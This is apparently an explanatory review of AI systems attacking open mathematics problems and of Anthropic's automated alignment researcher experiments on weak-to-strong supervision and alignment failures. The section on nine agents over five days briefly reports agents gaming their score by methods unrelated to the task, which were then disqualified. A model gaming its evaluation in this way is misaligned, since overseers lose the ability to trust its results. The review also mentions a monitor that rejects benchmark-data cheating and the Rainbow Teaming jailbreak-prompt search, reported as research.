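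The best model, Claude Fable 5, resolved 44% of a random sample of 100 conjectures with a spending limit of $200 each. The share resolved rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. If that pattern continued, resolving 64% would require about $20,000 per conjecture.

Successful attempts cost $6 to $10 on average, but if Claude Opus 4.8 used the full $50 on each of its 345 failures, the whole sweep cost about $18,700, or $127 per resolution.

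Adamczewski also let some agents search 476,000 mathematics papers, but this did not raise their yield. The agents may already have known the techniques these conjectures required, or may have been unable to find the right ones in the papers.

### FrontierMath Erdős: 2 of 68

Bloom has criticised using his whole database as a benchmark because the problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. For FrontierMath Erdős, he selected the open problems he considered most interesting and difficult. If a person solved any of them, the solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

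Five models each attempted all 68 conjectures once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. If each attempt used the full $300, Astra's 68 attempts cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per resolution.

One of the two, number 126, is to find how few different primes can divide the sums of all pairs from a set of n different whole numbers. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 have the sums 3, 4 and 5, which are divisible by the primes 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán showed in 1934 that this minimum grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a better bound. GPT-6 Astra's best proof shows that it grows at least as fast as √n. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, this raises the lower bound from about 14 to 1,000.

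Adamczewski and Bloom then let the same model make more attempts, some with larger budgets.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 | |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or over $44,000 for each of the five conjectures resolved. Many of the extra successes were additional solutions to problems the model had already solved. These solutions varied somewhat. For example, the six disproofs for problem 74 contain three distinct arguments.

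The "few hundred dollars" for DeepMind's agent is hard to compare with these figures because it is a cost per problem attempted, not per resolution. If the agent spent $300 on each of the 353 statements, each of the nine resolutions cost about $11,800.

### Sweeps from October 2026

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested seven AI agents on 50 problems, 40 with recently published solutions and ten open. Each agent had three hours per problem. Without access to outside sources, the agents each solved between zero and seven of the 40. With live web access, they each solved up to 27, but in 167 of the 181 successes across all agents, the agent had opened a source containing the solution. No agent solved an open problem independently.

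Erdős problem 152, one of the four that DeepMind's agent had unambiguously resolved, was among the 40. The agents tried it 28 times without access to the published proof and failed every time. So a problem that one system has solved can be too hard for others with a different budget and software.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two GPT models also typically stopped early, within about four minutes. When Yao and colleagues kept resuming the sessions, scores without outside sources rose from zero to four for Claude and from two to seven for GPT-6.1-sol. A low yield may therefore partly reflect how long the software keeps a model working.

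*Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that also automates the first step of the loop, listing the problems. It extracts open questions from research papers and tries to answer them. People then assess the results.

### Why the yields do not form a trend

| Sweep | List | Budget or cost | Checker | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 700 Erdős problems | One-week run | AI filter, then mathematicians | 1.9% (0.6% new) |
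| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 Erdős statements | A few hundred dollars per problem | Lean | 2.5% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 492 OEIS conjectures | About $10 per success | Lean | 9% |
| Adamczewski | The same 492 | $50 limit | Lean | 22% to 30% |
| Adamczewski | Random 100 of the 492 | $200 limit | Lean | 29% to 44% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 selected Erdős conjectures | $300 limit | Lean | 0% to 3% |
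| Yao and colleagues | 40 recently solved problems, no outside sources | Three hours | Lean | 0% to 18% |

Most of the variation in the table comes from differences between the problem lists, so the table doesn't show that AI systems improved quickly until August 2026 and then got much worse. The Gemini model that chose the OEIS conjectures deliberately avoided famous problems, while Bloom looked for the hardest and most interesting ones.

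The lists also differ in how much work people had already done on the problems. For 47% of the OEIS conjectures, the database entry lists no references or links about the sequence, and one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures. A model may have resolved many of the OEIS conjectures because it was the first to make a serious attempt. Mathematicians have studied most of the FrontierMath Erdős problems for decades.

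Even one list changes over time, because each sweep removes the problems it solves. Suppose a list has 20 easy problems and 80 hard ones. The first model solves all the easy ones, for a yield of 20%. A better model could solve those 20 and eight of the hard ones, but only the 80 hard ones are left, so its yield is 10%.

Comparisons on a fixed list avoid this problem, and two of them suggest rapid improvement. On the 492 OEIS conjectures, DeepMind's agent had a yield of 9%, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 30% with much simpler software and at a similar cost per success. Opus 4.8 came out only about three months after the Gemini model behind DeepMind's agent. On FrontierMath Erdős, only the newest of the five models resolved any problems.

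We know even less about attempts outside fixed lists. In May 2025 Google DeepMind opened the library of Lean statements to everyone, and its maintainers later froze a set of 100 open conjectures. Their own first runs, on modest budgets, solved none. They have since reclassified 17 as solved, including three that turned out to have older solutions, but nobody knows how many attempts people made or what they spent. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), which collects AI-assisted papers on open problems, likewise presents its results as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count of problems solved.

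### How many successes used standard techniques

Nobody has classified all the successes in these sweeps by technique, but the smaller sets give some indication. The first version of the Gemini study listed five new solutions, four of them simple. One followed immediately from a published theorem, one was at the level of a graduate exercise, and two were elementary counterexamples. The fifth, for problem 1051, had no obvious model in earlier work, though it too used a classical idea. Feng and colleagues think the right expert could easily have solved any of the five.

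Bloom similarly judges that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved before his benchmark were obscure and had solutions that were "straightforward modifications of well-known techniques". He exempts three famous problems, including the unit distance problem. It is too early to say whether the same is true of the five solutions from FrontierMath Erdős. Some are short and elementary, but Bloom expects mathematicians will need time to work out how the proof for problem 571 relates to earlier research.

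The solution to Problem 728 is one example of reliance on known techniques. Two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, solved it in January 2026 with GPT-5.2 Pro and a proof program called Aristotle. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the argument, which uses a nineteenth-century theorem by Ernst Kummer about the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. By this theorem, the number of times a prime p divides that number equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For m = 5, the number of ways is 252, or 2² × 3² × 7. In base 2, the sum 101 + 101 has two carries, which matches the factor 2².

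The AI system needed an m that produces many carries for every small prime at once. It proved by counting that the unsuitable values are too few to fill a long interval, so a suitable m exists. Erdős and Carl Pomerance had used similar strategies on related questions. The new part was extending the method to a more complicated divisor whose size grows with m.

The solution then became one of the known techniques, as in the sixth step of the loop. Modified versions of the argument solved problems 729 and 401, and Pomerance extended his earlier work to reach similar results.

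### Combining pairs of published methods in biology

In most of these sweeps the AI system was free to choose its technique, so we cannot infer from the yields how often a given combination works. A Google team tested this directly outside mathematics with a system called ERA (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*). A language model writes a program for a scientific task, a computer scores it, and the model rewrites the program to raise the score. ERA keeps all earlier versions, so it can return to one when further changes stop raising the score.

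One task came from genetics. Laboratories measure which genes are active in individual cells, but their data differ for both technical and biological reasons. Software has to remove the technical differences and keep the biological ones. Researchers compare such software on a public leaderboard with 13 measures of quality.

ERA first produced its own versions of 11 methods, ten of them from the literature. Aygün and colleagues then had it combine every pair, which gave 55 hybrids. To prevent ERA from fitting its methods to the test data, they let it search on one dataset and evaluated the results on six others.

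| Result | Hybrids | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Better than both parents | 24 (44%) | 18.3 |
| Better than one parent | 22 (40%) | 18.3 |
| Better than neither | 9 (16%) | 18.3 |

The last column shows what would happen if combining methods had no effect. A hybrid and its two parents would then be like three random draws from the same distribution, so the hybrid would come first a third of the time. The hybrids did better than chance, mostly because few were worse than both parents. In a second task, forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions, 11 of 26 hybrids beat both parents, compared with about nine expected by chance.

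These success rates are far higher than those in mathematics, but a hybrid only has to improve a score slightly, while a proof has to be complete. The methods also came from one field and addressed the same task, so ERA had little translating to do.

Combining methods also did not make ERA more likely to beat every published method on the genetics leaderboard. 29 of the 55 hybrids (53%) did so, compared with 6 of the 11 single-method versions (55%). Much of the gain therefore came from ERA's long search for better code.

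The best of the single-method versions also used part of a second method. Aygün and colleagues had asked ERA to improve a method that matches each cell with similar cells from other laboratories. On its 429th attempt, ERA added a step from another published method to remove broad differences between laboratories before the matching. The resulting program scored 14% higher than the best published method.

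## Whether recombination is enough for hard problems

Many of the solutions from sweeps rely on techniques that specialists already knew. Some researchers think that AI agents vary and combine known methods but stall when a problem needs a new concept. Others reply that combinations reach further than anybody expected, or that AI now also supplies new constructions. The results of 2026 let us test both views in mathematics.

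### Why agents might stall

Air Street Press's *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) summarises a talk by Roberta Raileanu, who leads Google DeepMind's team on open-ended AI systems. When agents and human experts work on the same open problems, the agents improve early and then level off, while the experts keep improving. Raileanu thinks agents are good at combining known methods but weak at the conceptual leaps that change a field.

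The summary cites no study for this comparison, but it matches the pattern in METR's 2024 RE-Bench study, which tested human experts and AI agents on seven machine-learning engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents used 2024 models, so the study is weak evidence about where agents level off now.

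Raileanu attributes the plateau to the lack of a suitable score. Hill-climbing finds only the best solution near its starting point, and breakthroughs often depend on work that had a different purpose. Early computers needed the vacuum tube, which engineers had developed to amplify radio signals and which nobody would have invented by improving the abacus. A search for such inventions would have to reward novelty and interest as well as performance, and novelty and interest are hard to measure.

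One of her examples comes from AI safety. Rainbow Teaming, a method from her team, searches for prompts that make a model break its rules. It fills a grid, with categories of risk along one side and styles of attack along the other, and uses what worked in one cell to start the search in another. Training on the resulting prompts made a model measurably more resistant to attack. Novelty was easy to measure here because people had chosen the grid's categories in advance.

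A lack of suitable data could also cause a plateau. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of William Farr, who found that deaths in London's 1849 cholera outbreak were concentrated in low-lying districts. Farr blamed bad air, but those districts were also closer to the polluted Thames. A model trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak well without discovering a microbe in the water, because the records contained no such variable. This problem limits a system that learns from one dataset more than it limits an agent that can read other fields' literature and request new measurements.

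Mathematicians had a similar doubt. François Charton of the start-up AxiomMath called theory building "completely out of reach right now" for AI in Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (May 2026).

### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

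Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance, one that occurs in many directions, becomes the unit. For example, 65 is the sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. It has 32 at distance √1,105. Larger numbers give more neighbours but need a larger grid, and the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

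In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. It found arrangements of n points in which at least n^(1+ε) pairs are exactly one unit apart, for some fixed ε > 0. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain and simplify the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

The argument starts by treating the grid points as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. In this number system 5 is not prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, a number at distance 1 from zero. Each prime that splits like this gives a choice between two factors, so s primes give about 2^s such numbers. But every extra prime enlarges the denominators, which makes the grid finer and adds points. The OpenAI model kept the set of primes fixed and changed the number system.

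1. Take a number field, which is a number system that extends the fractions by adding roots of polynomials. The proof uses fields that give each number f complex coordinates, where f can be as large as we like. In these fields, a number at distance 1 from zero in one coordinate is at distance 1 in all of them.
2. Choose a prime, such as 101, that splits into f pairs of factors. A single prime then offers at least 2^f choices, while the denominator stays the same however large f is. Not every choice corresponds to an actual number, but using higher powers of the prime provides enough choices to make up for the loss.
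3. Collect all numbers with the permitted denominator whose coordinates all lie within a fixed distance of a chosen centre. Their number n is at most C^f, for some constant C. If we add a number of length 1 to one that is not too close to the edge, the sum is also in the collection. On average, each number therefore has at least B^f neighbours, for some constant B above 1.
4. Plot one coordinate of each number as a point on the plane. The neighbours are now one unit apart.

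Both B^f and C^f grow exponentially with f, so the number of neighbours is at least a fixed power of n. For example, if B were 2 and C were 1,024, each point would have at least n^0.1 neighbours on average.

The real constants are much less favourable. In the simplified proof, the exponent for the number of pairs is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to 1.014. The best upper bound on it is still 4/3.

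### What the model borrowed

Most parts of the proof have precedents, which Alon and colleagues trace.

| Part of the proof | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Grid points as numbers in a number field | Erdős's grid, seen as a special case |
| Combining prime factors to obtain suitable numbers | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, who needed only one such number |
| Fields of growing degree that stay suitably compact | Golod and Shafarevich, later applied to codes and sphere packing |
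| Primes that split in all these fields | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna |
| Letting the degree grow in this problem | None |

A field's degree measures its size as an extension of the fractions, and here it is 2f. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), an AI system translated the proof into 14,831 lines of Lean, assuming only two earlier results, both about the fields of growing degree.

Most of the parts were available, but nobody had put them together, partly because most experts believed the conjecture and tried to prove it. Those who considered other number fields had little encouragement, because any fixed field gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, as Sawin's calculation shows. The bound improves only when the degree of the field grows. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample in fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but was intimidated because such calculations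 take a long time and often fail.

Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who commented on the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together and asked them to look for one. If she is right, the model's advantage was that it tried an unpopular direction with tools from another field, which is good evidence for the power of matching. Arul Shankar gives the model more credit and considers its ideas original and ingenious.

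To make such judgements more precise, Timothy Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits, someone without them could try all 2^k possibilities. Gowers suspects that the unit distance proof needs few hints, such as to look for a counterexample and to let the degree grow while the primes stay bounded. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related Erdős problem would need many more, because it contains several surprising ideas.

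By Gowers's measure, choosing one technique from a list of 500 takes about nine bits. If a proof needs three techniques in the right order, there are 125 million sequences to try. But if an agent can tell after each step whether it chose the right technique, 1,500 trials are enough. Recombination can therefore solve problems that need several techniques, provided that the agent can recognise partial progress.

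### From distances to sums and products

The growing degree soon became a technique that others could use. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that a large set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products of two members, where a number can be paired with itself. At least one of the two counts should grow almost as fast as the square of the set's size. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums but 42 different products, while the ten powers of two from 1 to 512 have only 19 different products but 55 different sums, the most that ten numbers can have.

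Within days of OpenAI's announcement, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) gave arbitrarily large sets that violate the conjecture. The construction multiplies a set with few sums by a set with few products, inside number fields whose degree grows with the logarithm of the set's size. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers.

Lemley and Chew (2026) later proved, in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, that this construction cannot produce a counterexample within any single number field, so the degree must grow here too. An agent that had recorded only "use number fields" after the unit distance proof would have left out this requirement.

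### The Unique Games proof

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 of the resulting manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

A unique game is a puzzle on a graph. The player gives each vertex a label from a fixed list, and every edge has a rule that pairs each label at one end with exactly one label at the other. For example, if there are two labels and three vertices in a triangle, and every rule requires the two ends to differ, the player can satisfy at most two of the three rules.

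If every rule can be satisfied, it is easy to find a solution by trying each label at one vertex and following the rules from there. Khot conjectured that the task becomes very hard when a small share of the rules must fail. With enough labels, it would be NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where, say, 99% of the rules can be satisfied from puzzles where at most 1% can. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none.

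Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard method's approximation is NP-hard. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) relies on the conjecture in this way to establish limits on dividing a network into two parts.

To prove the conjecture, one has to convert a problem known to be hard into a unique game. The conversion needs a code for the labels and a test that adds random noise. The test must nearly always accept an honest player's labels despite the noise, and must often reject a cheating player's. In 2018 Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer proposed a more complicated test but could not fit it into a complete proof.

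*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes how the OpenAI model kept the simpler test and changed the noise. The model placed the labels inside a much larger space of binary strings. The noise rarely changes the label that an honest player reads from a string, but any sufficiently rich family of linear checks detects it at least one time in eight. This let the model use a theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra unchanged. Much of the rest of the proof also comes from earlier work.

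Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She described the code as a recursive construction unlike either of the codes specialists know, and she still suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists. Because she knew the existing techniques well, her reaction is strong evidence that AI can do more than rearrange them.

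The code's components are classical, including quadratic formulas and the lines of a finite geometry, but almost any new construction is a combination of old parts when examined in enough detail. For the loop, it matters more where the code came from. It was on no list of techniques, so the model had to construct it while making known techniques fit together, which is part of the loop's translation step. A loop that only pairs existing techniques with problems, and stops when they do not fit, would not have found it.

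### How new the other October proofs are

Xie examined 38 of the 372 groups of results, chosen because their problems were prominent. An AI system read each argument, picked out up to three of its main devices and usually searched the literature for precedents. In the tables, Xie classed nine simply as "combination" and one as "incremental", and graded something in each of the other 28 as new or close to new.

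Some of the proofs that rely on combination are striking. Thompson's group F is a collection of ways to stretch and squeeze an interval, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether it allows a certain consistent way of taking averages. The proof that it does not uses a 1983 theorem from a different area about maps that move every point by at least some minimum distance. Xie grades this as a new use of a known result.

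Another proof concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps, and the proof lowers the best known upper bound on ω from 2.371 to 2.25. It uses a new inequality and doesn't give a practical algorithm. Xie calls the proof new, but the inequality combines three known methods, so another reader could reasonably have called the proof a combination.

Xie does not total the verdicts, because many are mixed and all are provisional. "New" means that the search found no precedent, and for some results Xie's system made no fresh search. A longer search may find precedents, as it often did for the Erdős problems. Choosing famous problems probably also raises the share of new devices, because people had already tried the obvious techniques on them. Not every manuscript is reliable. According to Liu, OpenAI withdrew three within days because of a sign error and revised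 fourteen. The Unique Games and matrix multiplication proofs have Lean versions.

Xie also reports that none of the devices is a new foundational theory, such as the large frameworks that have reorganised parts of algebraic geometry. Charton's doubt about theory building therefore still has some support. But a theory's worth becomes clear through years of use, so a survey made within days of the release could hardly have recognised one.

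These proofs are weaker evidence against Raileanu's view of machine-learning research. A mathematical agent can recognise a finished proof, even one that uses a strange new code. An agent that runs experiments receives a score, and a new concept may lower that score at first, as happened with early diffusion models. Empirical alignment research is closer to the second case.

### What the written accounts leave out

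Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compared AI accounts of results on 11 mathematical problems, including unit distances and fluid flow, with 58 human papers on the same problems. Ding trained text classifiers on other papers, for example to distinguish papers that explain methods from papers that announce results, and then applied them to both groups. Differences are given in standard deviations of the human papers' scores, and a positive number means the AI accounts scored higher.

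| Emphasis | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connecting fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Questions for later research | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explaining methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

The higher score for connecting fields fits the idea that AI is good at recombination, but the comparison is uneven. The human papers dealt with problems that AI systems later solved or advanced, so many of their authors could report only partial progress and had more reason to discuss limits and further questions. The AI accounts also came from only a few organisations, whose writing habits may explain part of the difference.

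We also can't tell from a finished text how somebody found the result. Authors usually leave out failed attempts, and a connection between two fields may have guided the search or occurred to the author afterwards. In the unit distance case, OpenAI's researchers used another AI tool to improve the presentation after the model had found the proof. The model's recorded reasoning is more informative. The model tried a wide range of ideas, mostly looking for a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. Gowers points out that even this record may omit part of the computation behind each step.

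Missing citations make it even harder to tell borrowed ideas from new ones. Xie found that one manuscript on charged particles never cites a paper that the summary of the model's reasoning mentions six times. Liu reports that after OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, researchers suggested that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

Poor explanations also weaken the loop's last step, in which successful methods are added to the stock of techniques. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games manuscript impossible to read without AI help. Somebody has to extract the reusable parts from such a proof, which can quickly lead to new results. Xie used a lemma from an October proof about three-layer circuits to derive a lower bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers.

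### Whether good problems could run out

A problem-solving loop also needs new problems. Ding reports Tao's argument that using outstanding problems mainly as benchmarks for AI can conflict with the broader aims of mathematics. This raises the practical concern that AI might use up good problems faster than people pose new ones.

The available data are indirect. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* counts 1,225 mathematics papers from March to August 2026 whose authors disclosed using AI to construct proofs, and 146 whose authors disclosed using it to formulate problems. Mathematicians evidently use AI far more to prove results than to find new questions. But a proof often raises new questions, so the ratio does not show that problems are running out.

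AI may also change who works on the problems that remain. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because there is no point now that AI solves them. If experts stop working on a field's listed problems, fewer people may notice what to ask next.

This would limit the loop because, in the long run, AI can't solve problems faster than people add them. Bloom's database had 652 open problems in the summer of 2026. Suppose people add 50 good problems a year and AI solves a fifth of the open ones each year. The list would shrink to 250 problems, at which point AI would solve 50 a year, as many as people add. If AI solved two fifths of the open problems each year instead, the list would shrink to 125, but the number solved would still eventually fall to 50 a year.

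Raileanu's team built DiscoBench, which can produce more than 400 million AI research tasks by varying the problem and the part of the method that an agent may change. Training on more varied tasks improved agents' performance on tasks they had not seen. But Raileanu also argues that most breakthroughs depend on finding the right problem, and a large supply of tasks does not show which ones are worth solving. In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Moradifam (2026) expects people to keep making that judgement.

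Alignment research is unlikely to run out of questions, because each new model can behave in ways nobody predicted. But it doesn't have enough well-defined tasks on which AI could systematically try known techniques.

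## Automated searches for alignment training methods

Before researchers can set AI agents to work on an alignment problem, they need a score that shows whether an idea worked. In 2026, Anthropic published two experiments in which automated alignment researchers (AARs) proposed training methods, ran them, and used such scores to decide what to try next. The April experiment covered one narrow problem, and the August experiment covered ten common failures of language models.

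### Learning from a weaker teacher

Researchers use weak-to-strong supervision to study how people could train AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model stands in for the human teacher, and a larger model learns only from the small model's flawed labels. The goal is for the larger model to outperform its teacher.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. In the main task, a model reads two chatbot answers and picks the one that people preferred. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

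- PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

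Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods for this task. Their best PGR was 0.23, which would be an accuracy of 64.6% in the example.

### Nine agents over five days

Wen and colleagues then started nine AARs, all running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in an isolated environment but could read the others' findings in a shared forum and download their code. The agents had no access to the correct labels. They sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR.

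After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97, or 79.4% accuracy in the example. The experiment cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including training compute.

The comparison with 0.23 somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the task, about a seventh of the agents' time. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were in effect selecting methods on the test data. Part of the 0.97 may therefore be luck or a close fit to one dataset.

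Some agents also raised their scores in ways unrelated to learning from a weak teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted these methods.

### Why different starting points helped

The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using tools for looking inside the model or changing how much weight each training example received. A second team of nine agents received no directions. It improved more slowly and finished with a lower score than the first team, though still almost three times the researchers' 0.23.

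To see why, Wen and colleagues had a Claude model sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the ideas are spread:

- H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. H is 3.2 bits if nine agents work on nine different families, and 0.8 bits if seven work on one family and two on another. The agents without directions soon crowded into a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, while the agents with directions stayed spread out. Each condition had only one team, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that an organiser can reduce the duplication that economists include in their models of research.

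More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. In preliminary runs, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many of the ideas were similar, and others seemed plausible but failed in practice, so the agents wasted computing time on them. Requiring a fixed sequence of steps, from idea to plan to code to full experiment, also lowered performance. Without that sequence, agents tended to run a low-compute test of an idea's main assumption before starting full training. If these observations hold up, they count against the strictest version of the loop, in which agents work through a fixed list of pairings. It would be better to let an agent drop a pairing after poor early results and choose another.

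Wen and colleagues also advise against selecting ideas by score alone. A good idea can score badly because of one wrong setting. An agent that reads the training records can find and correct the setting, while a program that keeps only high-scoring ideas would discard the idea.

### The EM posterior method, step by step

One method the agents found, EM posterior, corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It reached a PGR of 0.78.

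1. Ask the untrained student for its opinion. It sees each pair of answers with, say, three different prompts and in both orders, which gives six estimates of which answer is better. Using both orders cancels out any habit of favouring the first answer.
2. Describe each comparison with four numbers: the teacher's confidence, the student's average estimate, the variation among its six estimates, and whether teacher and student agree.
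3. Estimate how the teacher's error rate depends on these numbers. Since no correct labels are available, the method chooses the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
4. Combine the two opinions with Bayes' rule into a probability that the first answer is better.
5. Make the probabilities sharper where the evidence is strong and softer where it is weak, and train the student on them.
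6. Use the trained student's predictions to estimate the teacher's error rates again, recalculate the probabilities, and train again. The method does two rounds of this.

An example with invented numbers shows what step 4 does. The student gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. Suppose that on comparisons like this one the teacher is unreliable and picks B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is. The probability that A is better is then

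- (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 61%,

so the method overrules the teacher. If the teacher were reliable, with 90% and 10% in place of 60% and 40%, the probability would fall to 21% and the teacher's choice would stand.

Every part of the method has a counterpart in earlier work.

| Part of the method | Known technique |
|---|---|
| Several prompts, both orders | Averaging over prompts |
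| Teacher's error rates | Noisy-channel models from communication theory |
| Combining the opinions | Bayes' rule |
| Sharpening and softening | Temperature scaling |
| Alternating between labels and student | Expectation–maximisation (EM), from statistics |
| Student learns from labels it helped to correct | Self-training |

Much of the combination is old too. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene used EM to estimate the error rates of doctors whose records of the same patients disagreed, without knowing which records were right. Learning from a weak AI teacher is nearly the same problem. EM posterior mainly adds the strong model's own predictions and error rates that vary from case to case. It is therefore a good example of what the loop is meant to produce, whether or not the agent drew on the 1979 method.

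The other published examples are also combinations. The one with a PGR of 0.93 searches the strong model for a pattern of activity that separates true from false, then improves the student by trying small random changes and keeping the direction that makes its answers more consistent. Wen and colleagues found most of the methods intuitive but describe a few as "alien", such as one that keeps only the half of the training data whose labels best fit how the strong model groups similar texts. That method scored 0.75.

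### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

The researchers had reserved two other tasks, judging solutions to mathematics problems and judging computer code. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the results for two of the best methods, with their settings adjusted but their components unchanged. The first scored a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice what the hand-tuned methods achieved. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the untrained student's judgement, which is much weaker on code.

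The team also tried EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and a dataset of helpful and unhelpful answers. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls EM posterior the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues reported higher scores for other methods.

EM posterior needs the strong model's initial predictions to contain useful information, but on this dataset the model gave the two answers nearly equal probability. An agent could have checked this assumption before any training, as Ren's system tests the assumptions of a borrowed theorem. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the predictions too crudely, by making the model answer with a single letter without reasoning first. They tested only one method, so another might still transfer.

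Anthropic says the experiment does not show that current models are general-purpose alignment scientists, because the team chose a problem with an unusually clear measure of success.

### Ten alignment failures

The August experiment covered a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten kinds of bad behaviour with published benchmarks. For each, they chose a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve.

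A run began with four agents surveying the literature and writing a recipe for each method they found. Then five AARs, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an AAR did the following:

1. It read the survey and the leaderboard, searched the web and ranked a few candidate methods.
2. It wrote a short paper on the best candidate. The paper could not be changed after the results came in.
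3. It submitted its code to a monitor, another Claude model, which rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. It trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).
5. It received the scores from a separate program and posted them for the other agents.

This is close to the loop as a whole. The survey is a stock of techniques, and the leaderboard adds whatever worked.

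The score for one benchmark is the closed fraction, the share of the distance to a perfect result that a method covers:

- closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

On one hallucination benchmark, the untrained model scored 0.577. A method that raised this to 0.789 would have a closed fraction of 0.5.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the AARs tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three fractions. Closed fractions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0.42, and if any fraction is zero, the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by perfecting one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

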